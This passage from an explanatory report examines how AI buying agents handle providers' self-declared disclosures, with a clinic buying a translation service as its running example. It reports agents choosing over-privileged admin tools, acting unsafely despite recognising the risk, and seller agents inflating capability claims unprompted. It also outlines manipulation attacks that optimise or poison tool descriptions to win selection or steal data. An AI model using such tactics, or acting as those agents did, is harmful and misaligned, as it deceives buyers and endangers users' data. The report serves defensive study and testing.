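Google still uses another label that website owners write themselves, the description tag. It sometimes shows the tag's text under a search result but does not use it for ranking. A buying agent's developer could similarly include a provider's own summary in a report to the principal without letting it affect the agent's choice.

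### App-store privacy labels

The best measurements of self-declared labels come from phone apps. Apple has required app developers to fill in a privacy label since December 2020, and Google introduced its equivalent, the Data Safety section, in 2022. In both, the developer states which kinds of data the app collects and why. Developers have a reason to understate what they collect. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023), a comparison of Apple's labels with privacy policies, cites research showing that demand for an app falls when its label discloses the collection of sensitive data.

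*Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps automatically and compared the data they sent over the internet with their labels. Apple stated at the time that it had not verified the labels. The study found that 3,423 apps, or 67%, broke Apple's labelling rules. Most of these apps collected data that the label did not mention, and 1,628 gave a wrong purpose for some of the data they collected. For example, 347 developers stated that they needed data to make the app work but used it for advertising.

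Xiao and colleagues chose apps that handled sensitive data or whose labels disagreed with their privacy policies, so the 67% does not describe the App Store as a whole. But their software missed about 40% of the violations that people found by using the apps.

Studies of Android apps found similar problems. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) tested almost 5,000 apps and reported that 81% misrepresented their data practices. The researchers counted any undisclosed access to data as a discrepancy, but Google does not require developers to disclose data that never leaves the phone, or data that they process only briefly elsewhere. Some of the 81% may therefore have followed Google's rules, which Arkalakis and colleagues regard as full of loopholes.

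An easier method is to compare two statements by the same developer. *PrivPRISM* (Silva, Denipitiyage and colleagues, 2026) used language models to do this and found that the Data Safety section was inconsistent with the privacy policy for 53% of 7,770 popular games and 61% of 1,711 other apps. An inconsistency shows that at least one document is wrong or incomplete, but not which one. The apps' code suggests that the short label is usually the worse of the two. The games' privacy policies covered 66.8% of the sensitive data that the code could request, while their Data Safety sections covered only 36.4%.

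The newest audit covers apps for Apple's Vision Pro headset. In *AVP-Inspect*, Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues (2026) built a device that operated the headset automatically, used each of 324 apps for 20 minutes and recorded the network traffic. They found at least one undisclosed or wrongly disclosed data flow in 188 apps (58%). Apple reproduced the findings.

This audit also covered Apple's *privacy manifest*, a file inside the app that software can read and the closest thing on a phone to a machine-readable risk disclosure. Apple has required manifests since May 2024, partly so that it can check apps automatically. The more precise format evidently didn't make developers more accurate. Only 84 of the 324 apps had a manifest, and 41 of those contained violations. In 23 cases the developer declared in the manifest that the app did not track users, but the app was sending data to known tracking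 companies.

Probably well under half of these inaccuracies are dishonest, though none of these studies could observe anyone's intentions. Developers build apps partly from code that other companies supply, for instance to show adverts or count users, and they often don't know what that code collects. In the headset study, only 9.1% of the omissions from privacy policies involved data that the app's own developer collected. Some suppliers publish guides to filling in the label, but when Xiao and colleagues compared 18 of these guides with what the suppliers' code did, they found 14 incomplete, wrong or vague. Fawaz (2023) reports that Android developers overstate their data collection as well as understating it, and they gain nothing by overstating it.

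Carelessness doesn't explain every discrepancy. Arkalakis and colleagues traced discrepancies to the developer's own code in 41% of cases. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) found that six of 49 apps collected data despite labels stating that they collected none.

Telling developers about the errors has had little effect so far. Xiong and colleagues found contact details for 119 of the 188 developers and received ten replies. Two developers agreed to update their disclosures, and four disputed the findings. Some of those objections were reasonable, because Apple's categories can be read differently on whether a given number counts as a device identifier.

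For the clinic, the suppliers' code matters most. A small translation company may well rent its language model from another firm. It could answer "0 days" in good faith because it deletes its own copies of the letters immediately, without knowing that its supplier keeps them for a month. So the retention field has to cover subcontractors, and the agent shouldn't assume that an honest provider's answer is correct.

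### Company filings written for machines

A label can also mislead without containing a false statement. Companies listed in the United States file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and many investors use software to estimate how positive or negative the language is. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Investors' programs used the list to score reports, and companies could read it to see which words counted as negative.

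Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, used records of automated downloads to estimate how many of each company's readers were machines. After the list came out, companies with many machine readers used fewer of its words, relative to words from an older, general-purpose list of negative terms. The comparison matters because better news alone would be expected to reduce the use of both kinds of word. The effect was stronger among companies that needed to raise money and weaker among those with more to fear from lawsuits.

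Auditors and regulators check a company's accounts, but nobody checks whether it has replaced "loss" with "challenge". Investors adopted better text-analysis software, including BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and Cao and colleagues found that companies adjusted to that too. The evidence is observational, so other differences between the companies may explain part of the result. Still, it suggests that if the exact rule a buying agent uses to score descriptions is published, sellers may tailor their descriptions to it.

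### Labels that held up

A few self-declared labels have done better. One is ads.txt, which the advertising industry's standards body, IAB Tech Lab, introduced in 2017 to stop a fraud in the automatic auctions where software buys much online advertising. Sellers in these auctions state which website the advert will appear on, and fraudsters claimed that space on worthless sites was on a well-known newspaper's site.

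Under ads.txt, a newspaper puts a text file on its web domain that lists the companies allowed to sell its ad space and their account numbers. When a seller offers space there, the buyer's software looks for the seller's account in the file and can refuse the offer if it isn't listed. Google's ad-buying software began doing this within months of the release of ads.txt.

The file is still a self-declaration, since the newspaper writes it and nobody certifies it. But the newspaper loses money to impostors, so it has a reason to keep the list accurate. An impostor can't get around the list by changing how it describes itself, because it would have to change a file on the newspaper's domain.

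The success of ads.txt is limited. The file shows who may sell a site's advertising space, but not whether real people will see the adverts. Some publishers list hundreds of resellers, which could include a dishonest one. The file also helps only those buyers who check it.

The same idea would work for some of the claims on the clinic's list. If B claims that a certain firm audited it, the clinic's agent can look for B on the auditor's website, using an address it got from a source other than B. If A claims to use a well-known company's model under a special no-retention agreement, that company could publish a list of the customers who have one.

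Android's permission list stayed reliable for another reason. Google Play generates it automatically from a file in which the app requests access to things like the camera or the phone's location. A developer who leaves a permission out of that file doesn't get the access, so understating what the app uses is pointless. Google removed the list from its store around the time it introduced the Data Safety section, but restored it after developers objected. Unlike the permission list, which comes from the app itself, the Data Safety section relies solely on the developer's word, according to Arkalakis and colleagues.

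The Vision Pro audit offers some evidence that limits of this kind work. Apple's system doesn't pass raw data from the headset's cameras and eye tracking directly to ordinary apps, and it requires explicit permission for apps to use its more sensitive functions. Among 3,452 violations, Xiong and colleagues found none that involved raw sensor data, although 54 of the apps whose code they examined declared some use of the sensors. The tests were short and might have missed something, but the same developers who often misdescribed their data collection do not seem to have bypassed a limit that the system enforced.

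In each of these cases, a false statement either fails automatically or conflicts with a record that someone else controls, and the software reading the statement acts on the conflict. P3P had no such check. However, none of the successes concerns what a company does with data on its own servers, which is the clinic's main worry, and self-declared labels have a poor record on that subject.

### How far the comparison goes

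The error rates above shouldn't be applied to AI services. An app counts as faulty if any one of dozens of possible entries is wrong, and a form with eight fields has fewer places for an error. App developers fill in labels because a store requires it, while a provider answering a clinic's questionnaire wants to make that sale, which could make its answers more careful or more flattering.

Unlike Internet Explorer, a current language model would understand "This is not a P3P policy", and would very likely notice that a policy omits retention if instructed to check. It can also read the full policy as well as the summary, which the browser never did. The crudest evasions of 2010 would probably fail today. The O'Reilly string would be harder to catch because nothing in its text was wrong or contradictory.

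The browser was safer than an AI model in one respect, because it applied the same rule every time. Researchers could therefore work out exactly which policies it would accept, and Microsoft could fix part of the problem with a single setting. A model's decision may change with the wording or order of the descriptions, which makes its mistakes harder to predict and fix.

Internet Explorer only sorted cookies into acceptable and unacceptable, so a site gained nothing by describing its privacy practices as better than the rule required. A buying agent, by contrast, compares providers with each other, which gives each one a reason to claim slightly more than its rivals. Providers are therefore in a position closer to that of web pages competing for a place in search results, where the self-declared label did not last.

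## How agents misread honest disclosures

A buying agent can choose badly even when every provider tells the truth. For example, it may pick a tool with more power than the job needs. Suppose a clinic's software has two tools for filing translations. One adds a document to a single patient's record, and the other can rewrite any record in the database. Both descriptions are accurate and either tool can file the translations, but a mistake with the second could damage every record the clinic has.

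Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, call this over-privileged tool selection and measure it with 544 scenarios. Each scenario has a task and six simulated tools, three low-privilege and three high-privilege. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could do the task by itself, so an agent never needed a high-privilege one. The first call to each low-privilege tool failed with a temporary error, but the second worked. An agent had five turns, and it failed the scenario if it used a high-privilege tool before trying every low-privilege one.

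Six of the eleven models failed more than 30% of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B did worst, at 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Temporary errors caused many of the failures. GPT-5.2 used a powerful tool first in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In another example, Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, had to enrol a student in a course. When the ordinary enrolment tool returned an error and a request to try again, the model instead called an administrator's tool that skipped all the checks.

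The scoring is strict, since an agent that has seen two tools fail has some reason to try something else. The tool descriptions also contained no words like "dangerous", so the results don't show how a model would respond to an explicit risk label.

Ordinary safety training was little help. A method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests cut one small model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Telling models to prefer weaker tools helped more, but less after calls had failed. Yang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models, first on examples of careful choices and then with reinforcement learning that penalised early use of powerful tools. Qwen3-8B's failure rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little loss of general ability. The training used the same pattern of errors as the test, so the models may partly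 have learned that a second call works. None of the eleven models was released after June 2026.

The clinic probably can't retrain a commercial model, but it can withhold the powerful tool or require a person's approval for it.

### Knowing a risk and avoiding it

An agent may also understand a disclosure perfectly well and then ignore it. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, gave nine models three tests based on the same 328 risky situations:

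- Asked whether a short, abstract description of the situation was risky, the models said yes more than 98% of the time.
- Shown the full record of what an agent had done, they recognised the risk in 60% to 88% of cases.
- Placed in the situation just before the risky step and told to continue, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

These figures probably exaggerate the gap. The researchers built the situations from runs in which agents had already done something risky, so the last result doesn't describe everyday behaviour. Because every situation was risky, a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100% on the first two tests.

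One tested remedy is to have a second copy of the model review each proposed action before the agent takes it. The reviewer works from an abstract summary, since models judge those best, and sends back criticism until it accepts the action or reaches the limit on rounds. Across eight models, the average rate of safe action was 14% with no help, 45% with safety instructions and 69% with the reviewer. The agents were about as helpful with the reviewer as with safety instructions alone, so they weren't simply refusing to act.

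The newest of those models dates from early 2025. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The leading models acted unsafely 5% to 7% of the time when there was a safe way to do what the user had asked, and 27% to 40% of the time when there was none. With no safe way available, general-purpose open-weight models outside the leading group acted unsafely 58% to 83% of the time. The clinic's agent would have no safe option if A, B and C all kept letters indefinitely, and it should then buy nothing and report back.

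In these tests, 45 of the 86 cases that models had originally handled safely became unsafe when nobody could review the action before it took effect. In one case, the user gave advance approval to share customers' personal data and then became unavailable. An agent allowed to spend money unsupervised is in much the same position.

Shang and colleagues found that unsafe actions most often followed a failure to notice the risk, so recognizing risk now looks more important than it did in 2025. But noticing the risk didn't always prevent unsafe actions. In cases with no safe option where Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning had spelled out the consequences, the model still acted unsafely about half the time.

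In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside three mid-sized open-weight models, from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small families. They altered the models' internal activity to push the verdict on a forbidden action towards "block". This changed the models' preference for the action only 1% to 4% as much as an equally strong alteration aimed at the preference itself. Better self-criticism may therefore not be enough to stop a model from acting against its own verdict. Only the companies that make closed models can run this experiment on them, but the lesson is easy to apply. If a reviewer rejects an offer, the clinic's software should cancel the purchase rather than leave the decision to the model that proposed it.

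### Uneven choices among equivalent services

When several services are equally good, a model still tends to have favourites. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five tools that did the same job, such as forecasting the weather. They gave each group 100 requests and repeated every request five times, rotating the list so that each tool came first once. Their measure of bias is

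δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|

where K is the number of tools and Pᵢ is the share of requests that went to tool i. An even split gives zero. If one tool out of five gets 52% of the requests and the others get 12% each, δ is 0.32, meaning that 32% of the choices would have to move to make the split even.

For the seven models tested, the average bias towards particular tools ranged from 0.25 to 0.37, and most of the models favoured the same tools. The bias towards particular positions in the list ranged from 0.17 to 0.50. Faghih, Wang and colleagues also studied position bias using identical tools in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable*.

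The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely a tool's description resembled the request, but all the features the researchers measured together explained less than 40% of the variation. Some bias remained even after they scrambled the names and descriptions. Training data may partly explain the bias. When they gave a small model extra training on text about one tool, that tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

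A buyer loses nothing by always choosing the same one of five identical services, so this is mainly unfair to the sellers. The same habits could harm the clinic if they also decide the choice between services that carry different risks, which the experiment did not test.

As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list the tools that could do the job, and software then picked one at random. Of the tools the model listed, 99.6% were suitable, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones. The clinic should pick at random only among services that already meet its requirements. Otherwise A, whose claim is unsupported, would be as likely to be chosen as B, whose claim was audited.

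The models in this study were all released in 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones were less biased. More recent work suggests that this bias grows over a long session. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that models tend to reuse a tool they chose earlier, sometimes even when it is the wrong one. Starting a new session for each purchase should avoid this.

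### Unclear descriptions

Sometimes agents misread a disclosure because its text is inaccurate or incomplete. *From Docs to Descriptions* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions of 10,831 MCP servers with their code and sorted the defects into 18 types. In 3,449 cases the description gave the wrong meaning for an input, in 3,093 it didn't explain what the tool returned, in 931 it left some behaviour undeclared, and in 773 it left out side effects. A language model did much of the sorting, so the counts are approximate, and the data come from March 2025. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 856 tools and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions; 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly.

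These defects affect which service an agent chooses. In a controlled comparison by Wang and colleagues, a model chose tools 17.8% of the time when the description clearly explained what they did and when to use them, and 6.2% when it didn't. Complete information about inputs, results and side effects made less difference (14.3% against 8.4%).

The researchers also took groups of five real servers that did the same job and rewrote one server's description in each group. The model chose the server with the rewritten description 72% of the time. They compared this with the 20% expected from an even split rather than with the server's share before the rewrite, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. They ran both experiments only on GPT-4o mini, which is now an old and weak model.

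A well-written description doesn't make a service safer, so an agent that favors good writing may pass over a careful provider that writes badly. It may also pick a service that can't do the job. Liu, Lin and colleagues found in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* that models tend to call an irrelevant tool if the details of the request fit its input fields. For example, a model asked to translate a text might call a text-to-speech tool because that tool also takes a text and a language.

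When descriptions are too vague for the model to choose confidently, Trombino and colleagues suggest that the software ask each candidate whether it can handle the request. Each candidate checks its own records before answering. This should work well inside a company, but an outside seller has an obvious reason to say yes.

### Four errors of interpretation

An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from a clear disclosure. None of the studies above measured how often this happens with risk disclosures, but four errors seem likely.

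The agent may read a blank, such as C's retention field, as "no risk", which could be a serious mistake. The clinic's software can prevent this by filling in the cautious default from the field list before the offer reaches the model.

An agent may compare scores that have different scales or test conditions. GPT-5.2 made an over-privileged choice in 9.7% of Yang and colleagues' scenarios, but its first choice, made before any tool had failed, was over-privileged in only 0.9%. A provider could honestly publish either number. Tang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an average safety score of 1.27 out of 3, which an agent could read as 42%, but its pass rate in the same test was 18.3%.

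An agent may mistake a claim about a model for a claim about the service built on it. A's provider might truthfully say that its language model refuses requests for private data, based on tests in which the model could only write text. *Mind the GAP* (2026) describes agents that refuse such a request in words but make the forbidden tool call anyway. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found, in a single simulated setting, that models that followed the rules in text could engage in high-risk behaviour once they had tools. The service may also run a different model from the one tested. Blankenstein and colleagues got erratic results from DeepSeek's service because the company had updated the model without notice between their runs.

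Finally, the agent may overlook a risk that appears only when it combines two tools. Suppose B delivers each translation through a private link that works for an hour, and the clinic's logging tool posts every link to a channel that outside contractors can read. Each provider has accurately disclosed what its own tool does, but together the tools give the contractors access to patient letters.

### Testing a buying agent for these errors

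A builder can look for all these errors by varying one thing at a time and checking whether the agent's choice changes. The clinic could start with invented offers for which it knows the right answer.

| Change | Correct response | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the order of A, B and C | Same choice | Preference for a position |
| Reword "0 days" as "deleted on delivery" | Same choice | Preference for a style of writing |
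| Change "0 days" to "90 days" | Drop that service | Ignoring the field |
| Blank the retention field | Ask once, then drop the service | Reading a blank as "no risk" |
| Restate "2 errors per 1,000 letters" as "0.2 per 100" | Same choice | Confusing scales |
| Keep the error rate but change the test from medical letters to hotel reviews | Treat the service as untested | Ignoring test conditions |
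| Attribute a test result to the model and not the service | Treat the service as untested | Confusing the two |
| Add a tool that exposes another tool's output | Ask for approval | Missing a combined risk |
| Make every offer unacceptable | Buy nothing | Recognising a risk but acting anyway |
| Make the weaker filing tool fail once | Try it again | Over-privileged selection |

The test that changes the retention period to "90 days" is easy to forget, but an agent that never looks at the retention field would pass the order and rewording tests perfectly. The builder therefore also needs a change that should alter the agent's choice. A person should check that each rewording keeps the meaning. For example, "deleted on delivery" means the same as "0 days" only if both cover backups.

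Three offers have only six possible orders, so the clinic can try them all. It should repeat each test many times, because a model may give different answers to the same input. If an agent picks B in about 70 of 100 runs, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 12 or 13 between two sets of 100, so a shift from 70 to 65 is weak evidence of a real change. The builder should rerun the tests whenever the agent's model changes, and also at regular intervals, since suppliers don't always announce updates.

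## How providers word their descriptions to be chosen

Even when an agent understands every honest disclosure, providers still have a reason to word their descriptions to win the sale. Rewording costs them almost nothing, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how much rewording alone can affect an agent's choice.

### One added sentence

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest experiment, reported in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, an earlier version of their paper on unreliable tool preferences. They took 258 requests from a public benchmark, each with one tool that could handle it, and added a copy of that tool with an edited description. They ran every request with the two tools in both orders to separate the effect of wording from the effect of position.

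The precaution mattered, because even when the two descriptions were the same, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. (A model could call both tools or neither, so the figures don't have to add up to 100%.) Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, never used the second tool correctly. The researchers added "1" and "2" to the tools' names to tell them apart, which may account for part of the gap. *ToolTweak* (Sneh, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that such a number alone can change which tool a model picks.

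Faghih and colleagues then added one sentence to the tool's description, calling it "the most effective function for this purpose" and asking that it be called whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio was 4.4 to 1 with only the praise and 3.0 to 1 with only the request.

Most of the other additions had weaker effects. The table gives each model's ratio of correct uses of the edited tool to correct uses of the original.

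| What the edit added | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| "Most effective", and a request to be called | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| "Actively maintained" | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| A usage example | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| The name of a famous company or person | 1.1 to 1.4 | About 1 |
| A large number of users | 1.3 | About 1 |
| Several edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

On average, the ten models correctly used the tool with the assertive sentence in 81.8% of cases and the original in 7.3%. The effect was largest for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. It correctly used the edited tool in 87.2% of cases and the original in none, so reasoning gave no protection here. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and most are small.

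The two tools were identical, so the experiment shows that wording can determine which of two equivalent services an agent chooses, but not that it can outweigh a real difference between them.

### Rewording and measuring

Sneh and colleagues automated the search for persuasive wording. In their attack, a provider can change a tool's name and description but not its input format. It looks for the version t that maximises

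Σ P(the agent calls t | request q, the competing tools)

where the sum runs over a set of customers' requests. Divided by the number of requests, this is the tool's expected selection rate.

The search resembles the tests companies run on their web pages. A language model proposes a new name and description for the tool. The agent under attack then handles 100 requests, and software counts how often the agent picks the tool. The language model receives the score, its earlier attempts and the rivals' descriptions, and proposes another version. After ten rounds, the provider keeps the highest-scoring version.

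The researchers tried this on ten groups of five real tools that did the same job, so an even split would give each tool 20%. For comparison, they also pasted a fixed text into the descriptions, made up of four of the short claims that Faghih and colleagues had tested. The last two columns show what remained after a defence called paraphrasing.

| Agent's model | Original | ToolTweak | Fixed text | ToolTweak, paraphrased | Fixed text, paraphrased |
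|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% | 48.6% | 30.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% | 63.3% | 37.5% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% | 32.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% | 30.1% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% | 34.3% | 32.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% | 27.2% | 20.4% |

The rise from about 20% to more than 81% happened only on DeepSeek Chat. On the other five models the fixed text did better than ToolTweak, so a provider with no equipment could have beaten the automated search by copying four sentences. The ToolTweak figures are also slightly inflated, since each is the best of ten rounds. None of the six models is newer than 2025.

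A provider doesn't need much information to write a description that gets its tool chosen. An attacker who saw neither the requests nor the rival tools still reached a selection rate of around 60%, compared with around 80% for one who saw both. Two rounds of revision brought most of the gain, and descriptions written against one model often worked on others. In one case, Gemini failed to raise its tool's score and instead copied the names of competing tools, which the software rejected as duplicates.

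In the paraphrasing defence, a model rewrites every description in an objective style before the agent chooses. This worked well against the fixed text, and on Grok 3 Mini it almost restored the even split. It was much less effective against ToolTweak, and a provider who practised against the defence raised the rate at which DeepSeek Chat chose its tool back to 59.7%. One likely reason is that the defence rewrote descriptions but not names, so a tool called BestWeather kept its name. Another is that the attacking model had instructions to work its bias into factual claims, which survive a neutral rewrite. A paraphraser would probably remove "the most trusted medical translator" from service A's card but leave "keeps no data", which is worded as a fact.

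Sneh and colleagues also considered a filter based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Such filters can catch the gibberish that some attacks produce. ToolTweak's descriptions were ordinary prose, with slightly lower perplexity on average than the originals. The two sets of scores overlapped almost completely, so a simple threshold was useless. The manipulated descriptions tended to be longer, and length and perplexity together separated the two groups fairly well. The researchers did not build or test a filter that used both measures, and a provider could evade one by writing shorter descriptions.

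### Attractive descriptions for malicious tools

A provider may also want to be chosen so that it can steal data. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) simulated agents in ten lines of work, including IT operations and portfolio management, and gave each agent a fictional user's personal details with an instruction not to disclose them. They then offered the agent a data-stealing tool, using a search similar to ToolTweak's to find an appealing name and description for it. This text contained no commands and was in the correct format.

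The often-quoted success rate of 81% to 95% applies only to an attacker who knew the agent's field and its other tools. An attacker without that knowledge did worse, and much worse on two of the four models.

| Agent's model | Attacker knows the field and tools | Attacker does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

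These agents could call several tools in one job, so the figures are not market shares, as ToolTweak's are. They are worrying because an agent that called the tool almost always gave it the personal details too. In the tailored attacks, the agents still completed between 86% and nearly 100% of their tasks, so a user would rarely have noticed anything wrong.

Mo and colleagues tried two defences. Rewriting the user's request made little difference, which is unsurprising because the problem lies in the tool's description. Adding a rule to reject suspicious tools lowered the success rate of tailored attacks by less than seven points and that of other attacks by six to 22 points. Tailored attacks also succeeded at least 81% of the time when the agents reached their tools through MCP. All the models were released in 2024 or early 2025.

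### Reaching the shortlist

In the experiments so far, the agent's model could read every tool's description. A registry with thousands of entries has too much text for that, so a program in the agent's software, called a retriever, usually picks a shortlist first. It converts the request and each description into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. It then passes the few descriptions closest to the request to the model, which chooses among them.

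A description therefore has to match the buyer's request closely enough for the retriever to shortlist it, and then persuade the agent to choose it over the others. If it only praises the service, it resembles no particular request, so the retriever may never pass it on. A plain account of the job gets onto the shortlist but may lose to a more persuasive rival.

ToolHijacker, an attack by Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents*, builds a description from two parts for this reason. One part resembles the requests that customers are likely to make, and the other persuades the model to choose the tool. The researchers removed each part in turn, using one task and GPT-4o:

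| Description | Reached the shortlist | GPT-4o chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |
| Matching part only | 100% | 5% |
| Persuading part only | 65% | 63% |

The part of the description written to persuade the model worked almost every time the model saw it, but a third of the time the retriever left the description out. Five older, cruder methods, which simply placed commands in the description, succeeded at most 32% of the time against GPT-4o. Shi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the retriever leaving them out as well.

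GPT-4o chose the malicious tool 96.4% of the time from a library of 199 tools and 85.1% of the time from one with 9,650, over seven tasks per library. The attackers had no access to the real library, retriever or model, and practised on substitutes. The eight models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and even the least susceptible, Claude 3 Haiku, chose the malicious tool in at least 70% of cases. A perplexity filter set to flag fewer than 1% of honest tools missed 86% of the malicious descriptions.

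If the clinic's agent already has the addresses of providers A, B and C, they don't need to get onto a shortlist. If it searches a registry instead, they do, so honest and dishonest providers have the same reason to describe the translation of patient letters in the words a clinic would use.

### Four different acts

It would be a mistake to treat all of this as one problem, since some of it is ordinary selling. Four acts need separating.

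| Act | What A's provider might write | Older experiments that test it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest promotion | "Translates clinic letters from Spanish to English, including medication lists", if true | Faghih and colleagues, with usage examples |
| Unsupported praise | "The best medical translation service available" | Faghih and colleagues, Sneh and colleagues, Mo and colleagues |
| False statement of fact | "Keeps no data", when A keeps letters for a month | None on its own |
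| Hidden instructions to the reader | Text, meant for the agent's model and not for people, telling it to choose A | Shi and colleagues |

In the experiments, these categories overlap. The sentence that gained a sevenfold advantage combined praise with a visible instruction. "Actively maintained" and "trusted by over 100,000 users" sound like praise but are factual claims, which the researchers added without any basis. ToolTweak's model mixed praise with slanted facts. Mo and colleagues' tools concealed a theft, but the researchers varied the appeal of the wording, not the provider's claims about the user's data.

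Each of these acts calls for a different response from the buyer. Honest promotion needs no response. An agent can ignore praise without losing information, and it can reject a description that gives it orders, since a description doesn't need to contain any. False statements of fact are harder to handle because the agent can't tell them from true ones by their wording, and they may concern what the clinic most wants to know.

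### Praise and the models of 2026

The models in those four studies are now old, but *Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that newer ones are unaffected by sales talk. Wang's main tests asked GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models from 2026, to choose between two tools. As a preliminary check, he reused two of Faghih and colleagues' edits, including the assertive sentence, and each edit made both models choose the edited tool more often.

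Wang then tested praise separately from information, using four kinds: superlatives, claims of popularity among developers, claims of approval by unnamed experts, and promises that users would be delighted. A script checked that no phrase contained a number or a word about what the tool could do. With all four kinds together, nano chose the praised tool 44 percentage points more often, and mini 43 points more often.

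A checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, helped a provider about as much as one superlative. On nano, the specification added 28 points and a phrase like "world-class" added 31. With these models, a provider therefore gains no more by measuring its service than by praising it. Wang describes the results as provisional until independent raters have checked that the praise phrases make no factual claims.

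In a less controlled comparison, sales text improved a description's chances with all five models, but by different amounts. DeepSeek-V3 chose the sales-heavy description 95% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 68% of the time, compared with 50% for an even split. No single kind of praise had much effect on Claude.

Unlike most of the earlier work, Wang tested whether praise could make the agent choose a worse tool. Neither GPT-5.4 nano nor GPT-5.4 mini ever chose a tool that lacked the required region or language, however lavish the praise. But when the worse tool fell short on a number, such as a file-size limit, praise raised nano's share of wrong choices from 16% to 51% and mini's from 0% to 21%. Errors were most common when comparing the tools took some thought. With a 300 MB file to store, nano chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials when the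 worse tool was praised, and in half of trials when it wasn't.

So praise probably wouldn't lead the clinic's agent to a service that can't translate Spanish. But a retention period is a number with a unit, and praise did override facts of that kind. An agent might also recognize that "90 days" exceeds a one-day limit but miss that "one quarter" does too. The clinic's software, rather than the agent, should convert the units and apply the limit.

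One of Wang's tests directly concerned privacy, and its result was more encouraging. Praise raised a tool's share by at most three points when the tool asked for access to data that the task did not need. The user had stated that the task needed no personal data, which made the right choice easier, but a clinic can be just as explicit. Instead of asking only for "a translation", it can tell its agent that the provider must delete every letter within a day.

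### False statements about what a service can do

Two studies from October 2026 test false facts with stronger models. In the first, *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), seller agents were dishonest without being asked to be. Tang, Bai and colleagues took ten real data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram from a public store. They first ran every tool on every target, so they knew which tool could answer each of 360 questions per platform. They then gave each tool a seller agent and told it only to get selected more often. The seller saw an example of its own tool's output, all the current descriptions, and how often buyers had chosen each tool. It could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The buyers were Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol.

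With each of the five models tested as sellers, the descriptions came to promise data that the tools mostly failed to return. On Amazon, the vendors' original descriptions made an average of 0.4 such claims, out of twelve possible kinds of data. The average rose to between 0.9 and 1.6 with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and to 5.6 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. About half of what the Gemini sellers claimed was missing from the sample output they were shown.

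With the other four models as sellers, buyers did about as well as before. In 11 of 16 markets they did slightly better, because a longer list of a tool's real outputs helped them choose. With Gemini as the seller, the share of questions that the chosen tool could answer fell from 89% to about 30% on Amazon, where picking at random would have given 28%, and from 77% to 40% on Instagram. These sellers had copied each other until their descriptions were nearly interchangeable, and buyers took the first tool listed for 61% to 79% of questions. One database of seller contacts could answer none of the Amazon questions, but buyers chose it in rounds when its description presented it as a product tool.

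Adding one sentence to the sellers' instructions, asking them to claim only what their tools returned, left Gemini exaggerating only mildly. This helps honest vendors, but vendors write the instructions and buyers never see them.

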